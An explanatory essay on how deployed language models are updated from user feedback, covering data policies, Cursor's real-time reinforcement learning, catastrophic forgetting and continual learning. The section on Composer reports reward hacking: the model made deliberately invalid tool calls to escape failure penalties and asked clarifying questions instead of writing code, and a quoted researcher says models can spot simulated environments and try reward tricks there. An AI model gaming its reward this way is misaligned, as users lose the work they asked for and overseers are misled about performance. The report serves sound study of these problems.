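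Google gives the clearest account of how it uses bad replies to improve its models. Human reviewers read a sample of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses the suggestions to help its models respond better. Google is therefore saying that feedback enters training, but its account covers Gemini in general and doesn't identify a version that improved as a result.

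A thumbs-down can share much more than the rating. OpenAI users who have opted out of training may still share the entire conversation when they click it. The 24 hours of chats that Google collects with feedback can include uploaded files and data from connected apps. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services unless the user has copied it into the chat.

### Whose failures the developer doesn't see

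Under these rules, the bookkeeper's choice of account affects whether the date error can reach the training data. On a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may use the conversation unless the bookkeeper has opted out. If the accounting firm pays for ChatGPT Business, OpenAI excludes the conversation by default, and it also excludes those from its Enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. A developer that relied on user conversations would therefore learn about accounting mostly from freelancers, students and people doing their own taxes. It would see even less of what happens in hospitals and banks, where mistakes can do more harm.

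People who opt out are missing too, except when they rate a reply. Their rated conversations probably contain more very good and very bad answers than usual. Labs can also miss complaints about products built on their APIs. If a hospital's booking assistant runs on an OpenAI model and confuses 3 April with 4 March, the patient may complain to the hospital, and OpenAI may never hear about it.

Some customers go further and don't let the developer store their conversations at all. The Batch's *Inside Key Changes in Data Policies, Ox Alpha Revealed* describes a dispute over this in 2026. Anthropic required businesses using Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days so it could detect misuse spread over many requests. Many declined to use the model. Anthropic then planned to let them hold the data on their own servers or with a cloud provider, and OpenAI promised approved businesses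 that it wouldn't log their prompts and replies. Keeping data to detect misuse is different from training on it, but a developer that stores nothing can't even look up a conversation in which its model failed unless the customer sends a copy.

Developers have ways to fill these gaps. OpenAI lets API customers volunteer data, which it uses to measure quality and inform future training. DeepSeek collects failures from its employees and partners. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai anonymously offered a model free for a week under the name Ox Alpha. The Batch reports that this let Z.ai collect feedback from developers who didn't know whose model they were testing, and that Ox Alpha became the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter. Volunteers and people looking for a free model still aren't a representative sample of businesses.

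### Users who preferred the old version

An update to shared weights also reaches people who had no complaint. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to withdraw its older models immediately. 9to5Mac reports a strong backlash from users. Others were happy with the new model, and experts differed too. Raschka said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he used ChatGPT's quick mode for most everyday tasks. Lambert never used GPT-5's quick model because he disliked its tone and thought it made too many errors.

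OpenAI handled the next update, GPT-5.1, more gradually. It kept GPT-5 available to paying subscribers for three months so that they could compare the two, and promised plenty of notice before future withdrawals. Other older models also stayed available. It later gave GPT-5.2 Instant the same three months, until 3 June 2026. Free users didn't get this choice, and paying users who had built routines around an old model still eventually had to change them or go elsewhere.

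Changing the personality for everyone can also lead to the opposite complaint. To demonstrate GPT-5.1's warmer tone, OpenAI published a reply to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting. The reply ended, "Take a breath. You're good." Less than four months later, OpenAI was cutting phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." because GPT-5.2 Instant could sound overbearing. The two models are different, so the earlier change may not have caused the later problem.

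OpenAI also responded by letting users choose among eight styles with GPT-5.1, including Professional, Candid and Quirky, and it began testing finer controls for warmth, length and emojis. It said GPT-5.1 was better at following custom instructions, so the new weights should have made personal settings more effective.

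## March 2026: a coding model updated every five hours

OpenAI's numbered updates came weeks or months apart, but Cursor has updated Composer, the coding model in its editor, far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), explains how Cursor trains Composer on its users' behaviour and releases new weights as often as every five hours. Cursor says that it trains the model on users' reactions, which OpenAI did not say about GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.3 Instant.

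### The earlier version for autocomplete

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can observe many of these decisions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions. GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, had used a separate small model to decide when to hide a suggestion. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

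$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training therefore teaches Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether Tab can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor released the retrained model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

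Acceptance is an imperfect measure, though. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that training Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. After users complained, GitHub also began to count how many of the accepted characters people kept. Rejection can be ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone reading a long suggestion carefully could therefore reject it by accident.

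### The five-hour cycle

Composer does much larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project, so no single key press shows whether it did well. Suppose a programmer at the bookkeeper's accounting firm asks it for a script to import invoices, and the script reads 03/04/2024 as 4 March. The programmer deletes the faulty line and types "no, the day comes first". The cycle would then run like this:

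1. Serve. Cursor gives a checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses the model.
2. Record. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work. The deleted line and the complaint are the kind of response it looks for.
3. Score. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. Train. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes. One programmer's correction has a tiny effect unless many others point the same way.
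5. Test. The new checkpoint goes through Cursor's test suites, which look for significant regressions. One of them is CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
6. Release. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the next round begins.

Sending out a new model this often is hard because the files are so large. Composer 2, released in March, has about a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte. A training step changes the model only slightly, so Cursor and Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, send only the differences, which can be about 20 times smaller than the whole model. The servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI described this system in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.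 The two companies built it for training on simulated tasks, and Cassano said real-time RL uses it too.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor runs each evaluation with a fixed copy of the editor and the software behind it, so an unrelated change to the product can't be mistaken for a change in the model. A slow decline could still go unnoticed. If every update lowered the model's score on a benchmark by 0.1 points, no single test would look alarming, yet at nearly five updates a day the score would fall by more than 3 points in a week. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal this, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does so.

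### Why Cursor uses live users and fresh data

Composer trains mostly on simulated coding tasks. A developer can copy a computer and its files into a container quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who may leave out half the instructions or change their mind when they see the result. Jackson and colleagues considered training another model to play the user, but its mistakes would affect Composer's training. Another reason to want real sessions, according to Cassano, is that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it has learned will earn rewards there.

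Cursor updates the model quickly to keep the training data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose a checkpoint asks too few questions before editing, and users react better when it does ask. Training on those reactions makes the model ask more often. Feedback on the latest checkpoint shows when it is asking enough, whereas reusing the same data for a week would keep pushing it to ask more even after that point.

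Meta had also found fresh conversations more useful, but it could have a reward model score new replies before any user saw them. Cursor's scores come from users, so it has to release a new checkpoint to find out how people react to it.

The cycle may have to slow down as agents take on longer jobs. In March, feedback usually came within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. A programmer who leaves an agent working in the background may not look at the result for several hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the programmer will be judging finished work.

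### What the A/B test found

Cursor compared two versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The newer version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error, the length of the test or the number of updates between the two versions. The results also don't show whether the surviving code still worked a month later.

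These measures may also overlap with the reward. Cassano declined to describe the reward in detail, but said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad with the model's work. If dissatisfied messages lower the reward, this test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings.

### Why it takes a crowd

A 3% change is difficult to detect. Assume that 10% of Composer's replies draw a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor hasn't published the real rate, so this figure is only for illustration. A relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate down to 9.687%, a difference of 0.313 percentage points. Experimenters commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $p$ is the original rate and $\delta$ is the difference, a rule of thumb gives the number of interactions needed in each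 arm of the test:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{16\times0.1\times0.9}{0.00313^2}\approx147{,}000$$

The two arms together need about 294,000 interactions. Tab receives that many requests in about a minute, while a programmer who sent 50 a day would take 16 years to supply them. If only 5% of replies drew a complaint, each arm would need about 310,000 interactions. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because the rule treats every interaction as independent and one person's reactions tend to be similar.

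Training on real use also requires many users. Dzhulgakov explained that on a simulated task, a model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same prompt, and training can compare them. A real user sees only one attempt, so if the programmer throws it away, Cursor can't easily tell whether Composer did a bad job or the task was too hard for any version of it. Differences in task difficulty average out only over many users, and Jackson and colleagues found that they needed large batches to make progress.

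Cursor plans to tailor Composer to particular organisations, where small improvements would take longer to detect. At 50 requests per person per day, a firm with 100 programmers would need about two months to detect the same 3% improvement, but less than a week to detect a 10% improvement. Smaller firms would have to rely on bigger effects or other kinds of training.

Real-time RL also can't produce a good model from scratch, because people stop using a bad one and then give no feedback. Dzhulgakov called it the "cherry on top" of simulated training. Cursor's benchmark scores fit that description. They rose from 44.2% on CursorBench for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the gain to further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Simulated tasks remained central to Composer 2.5, for which Cursor created harder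 synthetic ones.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer makes tool calls to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since discarding the example meant it avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

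The other hack was subtler because Cursor does want Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question instead when an edit looked risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question never became less rewarding than doing the work, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

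Tab's simplified reward shows how this can happen, although Composer's real reward is different and unpublished. An edit with a 20% chance of being accepted would score −0.05 on average, and doing nothing would score 0. Doing nothing is often right for autocomplete, because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion, but a programmer who has asked Composer for an import script needs the script. Meta had worried that training on users' reactions would cause the opposite problem by discouraging clarifying questions. Whether a model asks too much or too little can depend on how the reward scores a response with no answer.

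The second hack could also have improved Cursor's published measures. If a model attempts only easy edits, a larger share of them will probably survive, and asking a question takes less time than writing code. Those figures alone could therefore make the hack look like progress. The share of responses containing edits would help to rule this out, but Jackson and colleagues don't report it for the A/B test.

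### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. This is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

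Cursor's own examples only modestly support the argument. Monitoring caught the fall in editing, and Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. Users may well have been annoyed to get questions instead of code, but the reward still favoured the questions until staff changed it. Monitoring can also find hacks in simulations, as it did with Composer 2.5.

GitHub's experience is better evidence for the argument, since feedback from programmers helped persuade it to stop focusing on the acceptance rate. People are good at noticing when an assistant wastes their time, but they are less likely to notice within an hour that an edit has introduced a security flaw, or that an import script will put April's invoices in March. They may also keep a mediocre edit because fixing it would take longer than putting up with it. Live users probably expose hacks that make Composer annoying,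 but a hack that produces plausible code could survive much longer.

### Have other developers done the same?

Cursor appears to be the only developer to have publicly described training a large model on its users' behaviour and releasing updated versions several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in their account of Tab that most other providers release new models every few months. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning for a Copilot model that suggests edits, but an automatic grader scored that model's suggestions on a collection of code samples.

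Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a second case, but the quick succession of its early versions doesn't establish that xAI was changing the weights every week or training them on users' reactions. Beta 2 arrived in early March 2026, about two weeks after the first beta. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction following, fewer made-up facts and more precise image searches. xAI also appears to have offered developers fixed versions. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) lists three Grok 4.20 models with "0309" in their names, apparently for 9 March, and AI companies usually date a model's name so that customers can keep using the same weights.

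Cursor's newer models also come out as numbered releases. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's company SpaceX, and Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens recording how programmers work with code and agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Grok 4.7 followed with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. In November, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was in reinforcement learning ahead of a limited rollout, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The editor is now called Grok Build, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues with these models.

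### Why the cycle is still staged

Composer's updates come closer than any numbered release to Fridman's idea of weights that change rapidly and frequently. But Composer doesn't learn during a session, so a programmer's correction can take effect only when Cursor releases another checkpoint, which also goes to other users. Cursor can reject a checkpoint that fails the tests, although five hours leaves much less time for safety testing than several months.

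So the method is a very fast staged update, but each round of real-time RL adjusts Composer's current weights, whereas Meta rebuilt its chat model from Llama 3.1 for each version. Small lessons can therefore build up in Composer's weights from one checkpoint to the next, until Cursor changes the base model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it didn't inherit the adjustments that users' reactions had made to Composer 1.5's weights. Cursor could pass those lessons on only by reusing the recorded sessions, the repaired rewards and the tests.

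## 2025 and 2026: what an update keeps and what it breaks

When Cursor changed Composer's base model, it lost the weights it had adjusted using users' reactions. A survey by Jiang and colleagues treats breaks like this as one of three long-term problems in maintaining a language model. A new base inherits only the developer's data and methods, which the survey calls "implicit inheritance". If the new base has a different architecture or tokeniser, the developer can't copy the old adjustments across because they no longer correspond to anything in the new model.

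Continuing from the old weights also has a drawback. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of training reduce a model's plasticity, so the same improvement takes longer training and larger changes. A developer that wants a much better model will therefore probably switch to a new base eventually, and must then rely on its archive of conversations, corrected examples, graders and tests.

The survey recommends a "capability registry", which stores the material needed to rebuild each ability, along with tests that give comparable results across versions. The material might be training examples, an adapter or the old model's recorded outputs. Jiang and colleagues looked for planned transfers of this kind in the public documents of six general models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4, and found no evidence. Companies publish little about how they upgrade their models, so they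 may be making such transfers without describing them.

### A test kept and a test lost

Suppose a developer fixed the bookkeeper's date error in version 5 by training on 300 spreadsheets. It held back another 40 for testing, and version 5 gets 38 of them right. The developer then builds version 6 on a new base model and runs the same test before release. The first candidate gets only 25 right, so the developer adds the 300 spreadsheets to the new post-training data, and the next candidate gets 39 right. If the new base model had read the dates correctly without the added spreadsheets, the developer would have learned from the test that it didn't need to add them.

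Now suppose the developer deleted all the spreadsheets when its retention period for user data ended. The candidate is just as bad at dates, but its overall accounting score has gone up, so nobody notices. Version 6 goes out, and the bookkeeper finds April's invoices in March again. The developer has to wait for complaints and then build the task again. To the bookkeeper, the model has forgotten the lesson, but no training run erased it, because version 6 never learned it.

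### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

When a developer does continue from the old weights, it has four main ways to limit catastrophic forgetting:

- Mixing in old data, known as replay. Meta did this when it added some of Llama 3.1's original training data to each version of its chat model. The developer must still have the data and be allowed to use it. Otherwise, a model can generate imitations of the old data, which may contain errors.
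- Penalising change. The developer estimates how much each weight matters to the old abilities and makes the important ones costly to move.
- Separate modules. The old weights stay fixed, and the new lesson goes into an adapter or another added part. The system then needs a way to choose the right module for each request.
- Distillation from the old model. Training pulls the new model's probabilities towards those the old model gives for the same text. Jiang and colleagues also recommend this when the two models have different architectures.

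The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation. If $\theta_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $\tilde\theta_k$ its value before the new training and $F_k$ its estimated importance, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

The penalty for moving a weight with an importance of 100 is a hundred times the penalty for moving one with an importance of 1 by the same amount. Raising $\lambda$ protects old abilities but makes new ones harder to learn. The method also depends on good estimates of importance, which are hard to get for a model with billions of weights.

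### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The choice of training method also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

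Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and hardly changed scores on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning also improved performance on the new task, but with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

The researchers found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers, which they measured by KL divergence. If the original model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained model gives it $\pi(y)$, then

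$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Take the bookkeeper's date, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 April" (right) | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| "April 3" (right) | 10% | 16% | 91% |
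| "4 March" (wrong) | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.64 | 1.85 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already writes, so in this example it keeps the old preference for "3 April" over "April 3". The imitating model also had to adopt the wording of whoever wrote the examples, and it moved almost three times as far from its starting point. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this explanation with a simple mathematical model, in which training on entirely correct examples still causes forgetting because the learner also fits their style.

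To test the link with KL divergence more thoroughly, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and checked how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

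Supervised training could forget even less than reinforcement learning if researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to answer. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which on-policy data makes easier. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. By this account, Meta's chat model was at greater risk of forgetting when trained on a larger model's replies than when trained on its own.

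### Learning from examples without moving far

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to learn from these examples with on-policy data. One copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees a question and a worked example. Another copy sees only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the second copy's probabilities, word by word, towards the teacher's. Cursor's textual feedback for Composer 2.5 works in much the same way, with a hint in place of the worked example.

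The teacher was both accurate and close to the original model. On a test of tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when acting as the teacher, with a worked example in the prompt. The KL divergence between the teacher and the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A model that learned three skills in sequence from this kind of teacher kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained by imitation began losing each skill once it started on the next.

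The method also worked for new facts. After training on natural disasters from 2025, the model gave fully correct answers to 89% of direct questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to make good use of the examples. It did better by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. Some models learned to begin answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. The researchers still saw some loss of old abilities, and they left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

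### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier experiments had been too easy. Older benchmarks may have been in the models' pretraining data, which would make the abilities they test easier to retain. They trained models that handle pictures and text on five sets of tasks released in 2025, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting here as well.

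Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning, as Meta did. In these experiments the penalty slowed learning without preventing forgetting, because it measured the change only on the new task. Luo and colleagues proved that what limits forgetting is the change on the old one. If $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task, the loss in average reward on that task is at most

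$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of reward of no more than 0.22. That is a weak guarantee for such a small change, and the developer needs prompts from the old task to calculate it. Luo and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require storing prompts. It penalises changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting in their tests.

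Other results from 2026 also weaken the link *RL's Razor* found between KL divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link on two collections of new knowledge. A larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one collection but often with less on the other, a set of biomedical questions, though there were only six measurements for each model and collection. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems during a single reinforcement learning run and finds that a model can forget how to solve some it had already learned. Replaying the model's earlier successes helped it retain more of them.

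A small KL divergence on the new task therefore doesn't show that the model has kept its other abilities. If the developer trains version 6 on spreadsheets and the model's answers about spreadsheets change only slightly, the developer still has to test whether the model can write a polite refusal in Hindi.

### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose a model's score rises from 80 to 84 out of 100 tasks. It could have repaired four tasks and broken none, but the details might also look like this:

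| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 |

The update repaired ten tasks and broke six, which researchers call "negative flips". To find them, a developer has to store the old version's result on each task, not just its total score.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how far changes spread beyond what an update is meant to affect. Before training, the developer commits to a "declared change envelope", a description of the inputs on which the model's behaviour should change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can change it later. After training, the old and new versions answer the same questions, and every answer that differs outside the envelope counts as leakage. The method needs no answer key because it compares the two versions with each other.

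The researchers used about 34,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, from eleven domains. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions. After training, 9.9% of its answers on other subjects were different, compared with 0.7% when they ran the old model twice with the questions grouped differently. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown a small improvement. But 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong, which works out to about 4.4% going from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong.

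Another update taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. In the training questions, business was always option C, and the model partly learned to choose C. It also chose C on unrelated questions, and its accuracy outside news classification fell by 10.5 points.

Across 256 trained models, leakage closely followed KL divergence on inputs outside the envelope, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This fits Luo and colleagues' argument that developers should measure change on the old tasks. Usama and Qadir reduced leakage with a form of distillation they call anchoring. During training, a penalty keeps the model's answer probabilities close to the old model's on a sample of ordinary questions in the same format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

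| Update | Intended gain, plain | Leakage, plain | Intended gain, anchored | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2.2 points | 9.9% | 2.2 points | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | 8.1 points | 9.5% | 6.9 points | 2.2% |
| News filing rule | 82.7 points | 21.8% | 84.3 points | 1.6% |

The medical gain shrank from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2 on a larger set of questions. Replay and a penalty on weight changes did much less than anchoring to contain the medical and filing updates, leaving leakage between 6.5% and 20.4% across two models. Anchoring also helped when changes accumulated. After four plain updates in a row, Qwen2.5-7B gave a different answer from the original on 19% of questions outside all the declared envelopes, compared with 4.3% after four anchored updates.

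Even leakage is an average, so it can hide a concentrated loss. An anchored update that taught Qwen2.5-7B altered facts changed only 5.3% of answers outside its envelope, but it changed about 90% of answers to questions about closely related facts that should have stayed the same.

This method would be hard to apply to a release like GPT-5.1, because OpenAI meant to change the model's tone almost everywhere, and an envelope that covers everything has no leakage by definition. The method also works poorly on open-ended chat, where grouping the prompts differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even though the models had not changed. It is better suited to a narrow repair with definite answers, such as the one for dates.

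### Facts that go out of date

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, and separates two kinds of change. In the first, a model meets a new domain and should add a skill while keeping its old ones. In the second, the task stays the same but the facts change over time, so the model has to replace some of what it knows. The paper calls failing to replace outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing".

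The researchers tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including some that changed only the prompt. To test learning in new domains, they trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A version of self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. A method that rewrites the prompt gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage.

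The test on drifting facts used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each method had to learn the facts that had changed between snapshots without disturbing the rest. This time self-distillation struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning did best among the methods that changed the weights, although it averaged only 1.6 points above the starting model. It did poorly on a third task, predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were mostly noise.

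Two differences may explain why self-distillation did poorly in the Wikipedia experiment when Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported 89% for new facts. Their new facts were about disasters and didn't contradict anything the model had learned before, and their teacher could also see a worked example. In the Wikipedia experiment, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which still had the outdated facts. Preserving the old model's answers is a good way to prevent regressions, but it makes new facts harder to learn when those answers are no longer true.

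These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, so the ranking of methods could differ for larger models. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a second benchmark of changing facts, also found that most existing methods struggled, including ones that look facts up in documents instead of changing the weights.

Developers have the same problem with their saved tests. If a sales tax rate rises in April, a model that still applies the old rate hasn't forgotten anything, but it will get the bookkeeper's new invoices wrong. A test based on the old rate would count the correct answer as a regression, so the developer has to revise the test too, and check that the model still uses the old rate for March.

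## 2025 and 2026: attempts to make deployed models learn

A new release can correct an outdated tax rate for everyone, but until it arrives, the model repeats the error however often a bookkeeper objects. Raschka counts a series of releases as continual learning despite this delay. Others think the delay shows that models lack a human worker's ability to remember a correction the next day. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and new companies worked on deployment-time learning, in which a system changes through its own experience while people use it.

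### The argument from learning on the job

By June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they didn't improve because he couldn't give them high-level feedback that lasted. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

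Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought this would fail however good the instructions became.

The comparison fits a new release less well, because training changes the model's weights rather than just giving it better notes. Patel answered that reinforcement learning on prepared tasks still isn't the deliberate, adaptive way people learn. His human editors improved by noticing small things, without him having to build a training environment for each part of their job.

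In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel noted that labs were buying environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. But the environments could still be worth buying for the years before such learners exist. Patel's own forecast gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

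Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the phrase "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary, since "all learning is continual" and not a special phase. He and Javed, his former student, believe that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. They also consider relying on synthetic data a big mistake.

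The hypothesis doesn't specify how often a model must be updated. Cursor's five-hour cycle also updates a model from real experience, though it pools that experience from many users. The hypothesis is a stronger objection to relying on releases when the missing knowledge is local. Even with faster releases, no lab will train its shared model on the nicknames of one firm's clients.

### Can context do the same job?

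Lambert replied to Patel in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected systems built on language models to learn continually, but not in the way humans do, much as an airliner flies without imitating a bird. He thought people hadn't yet given the models enough context, and he knew of nobody who had put everything relevant to their job into a form a model could easily read. He had never tried giving a model everything he had published in the newsletter, though by one model's estimate it came to only 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into the largest context windows of 2025. He predicted better management of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

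Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that models learn from a great deal of data in training, before they start work, and that in-context learning is a weaker, shorter-lived version of learning on the job. He said the two together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He noted that a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it into its context. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.

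Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what earlier workers learned, while his editors have no such record of his tastes. He had also seen Claude Code summarise a long session and then undo an optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

Context length is also a practical limit. Patel said that context windows had grown little in about two years and that people found models got worse as the windows filled up. Amodei called this an engineering problem. The developer has to train the model on long contexts, then find room on its chips for the intermediate results the model stores for every token. A longer window may still not satisfy Patel, because it holds more text and his complaint is about things people don't write down.

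### An editor's unwritten house style

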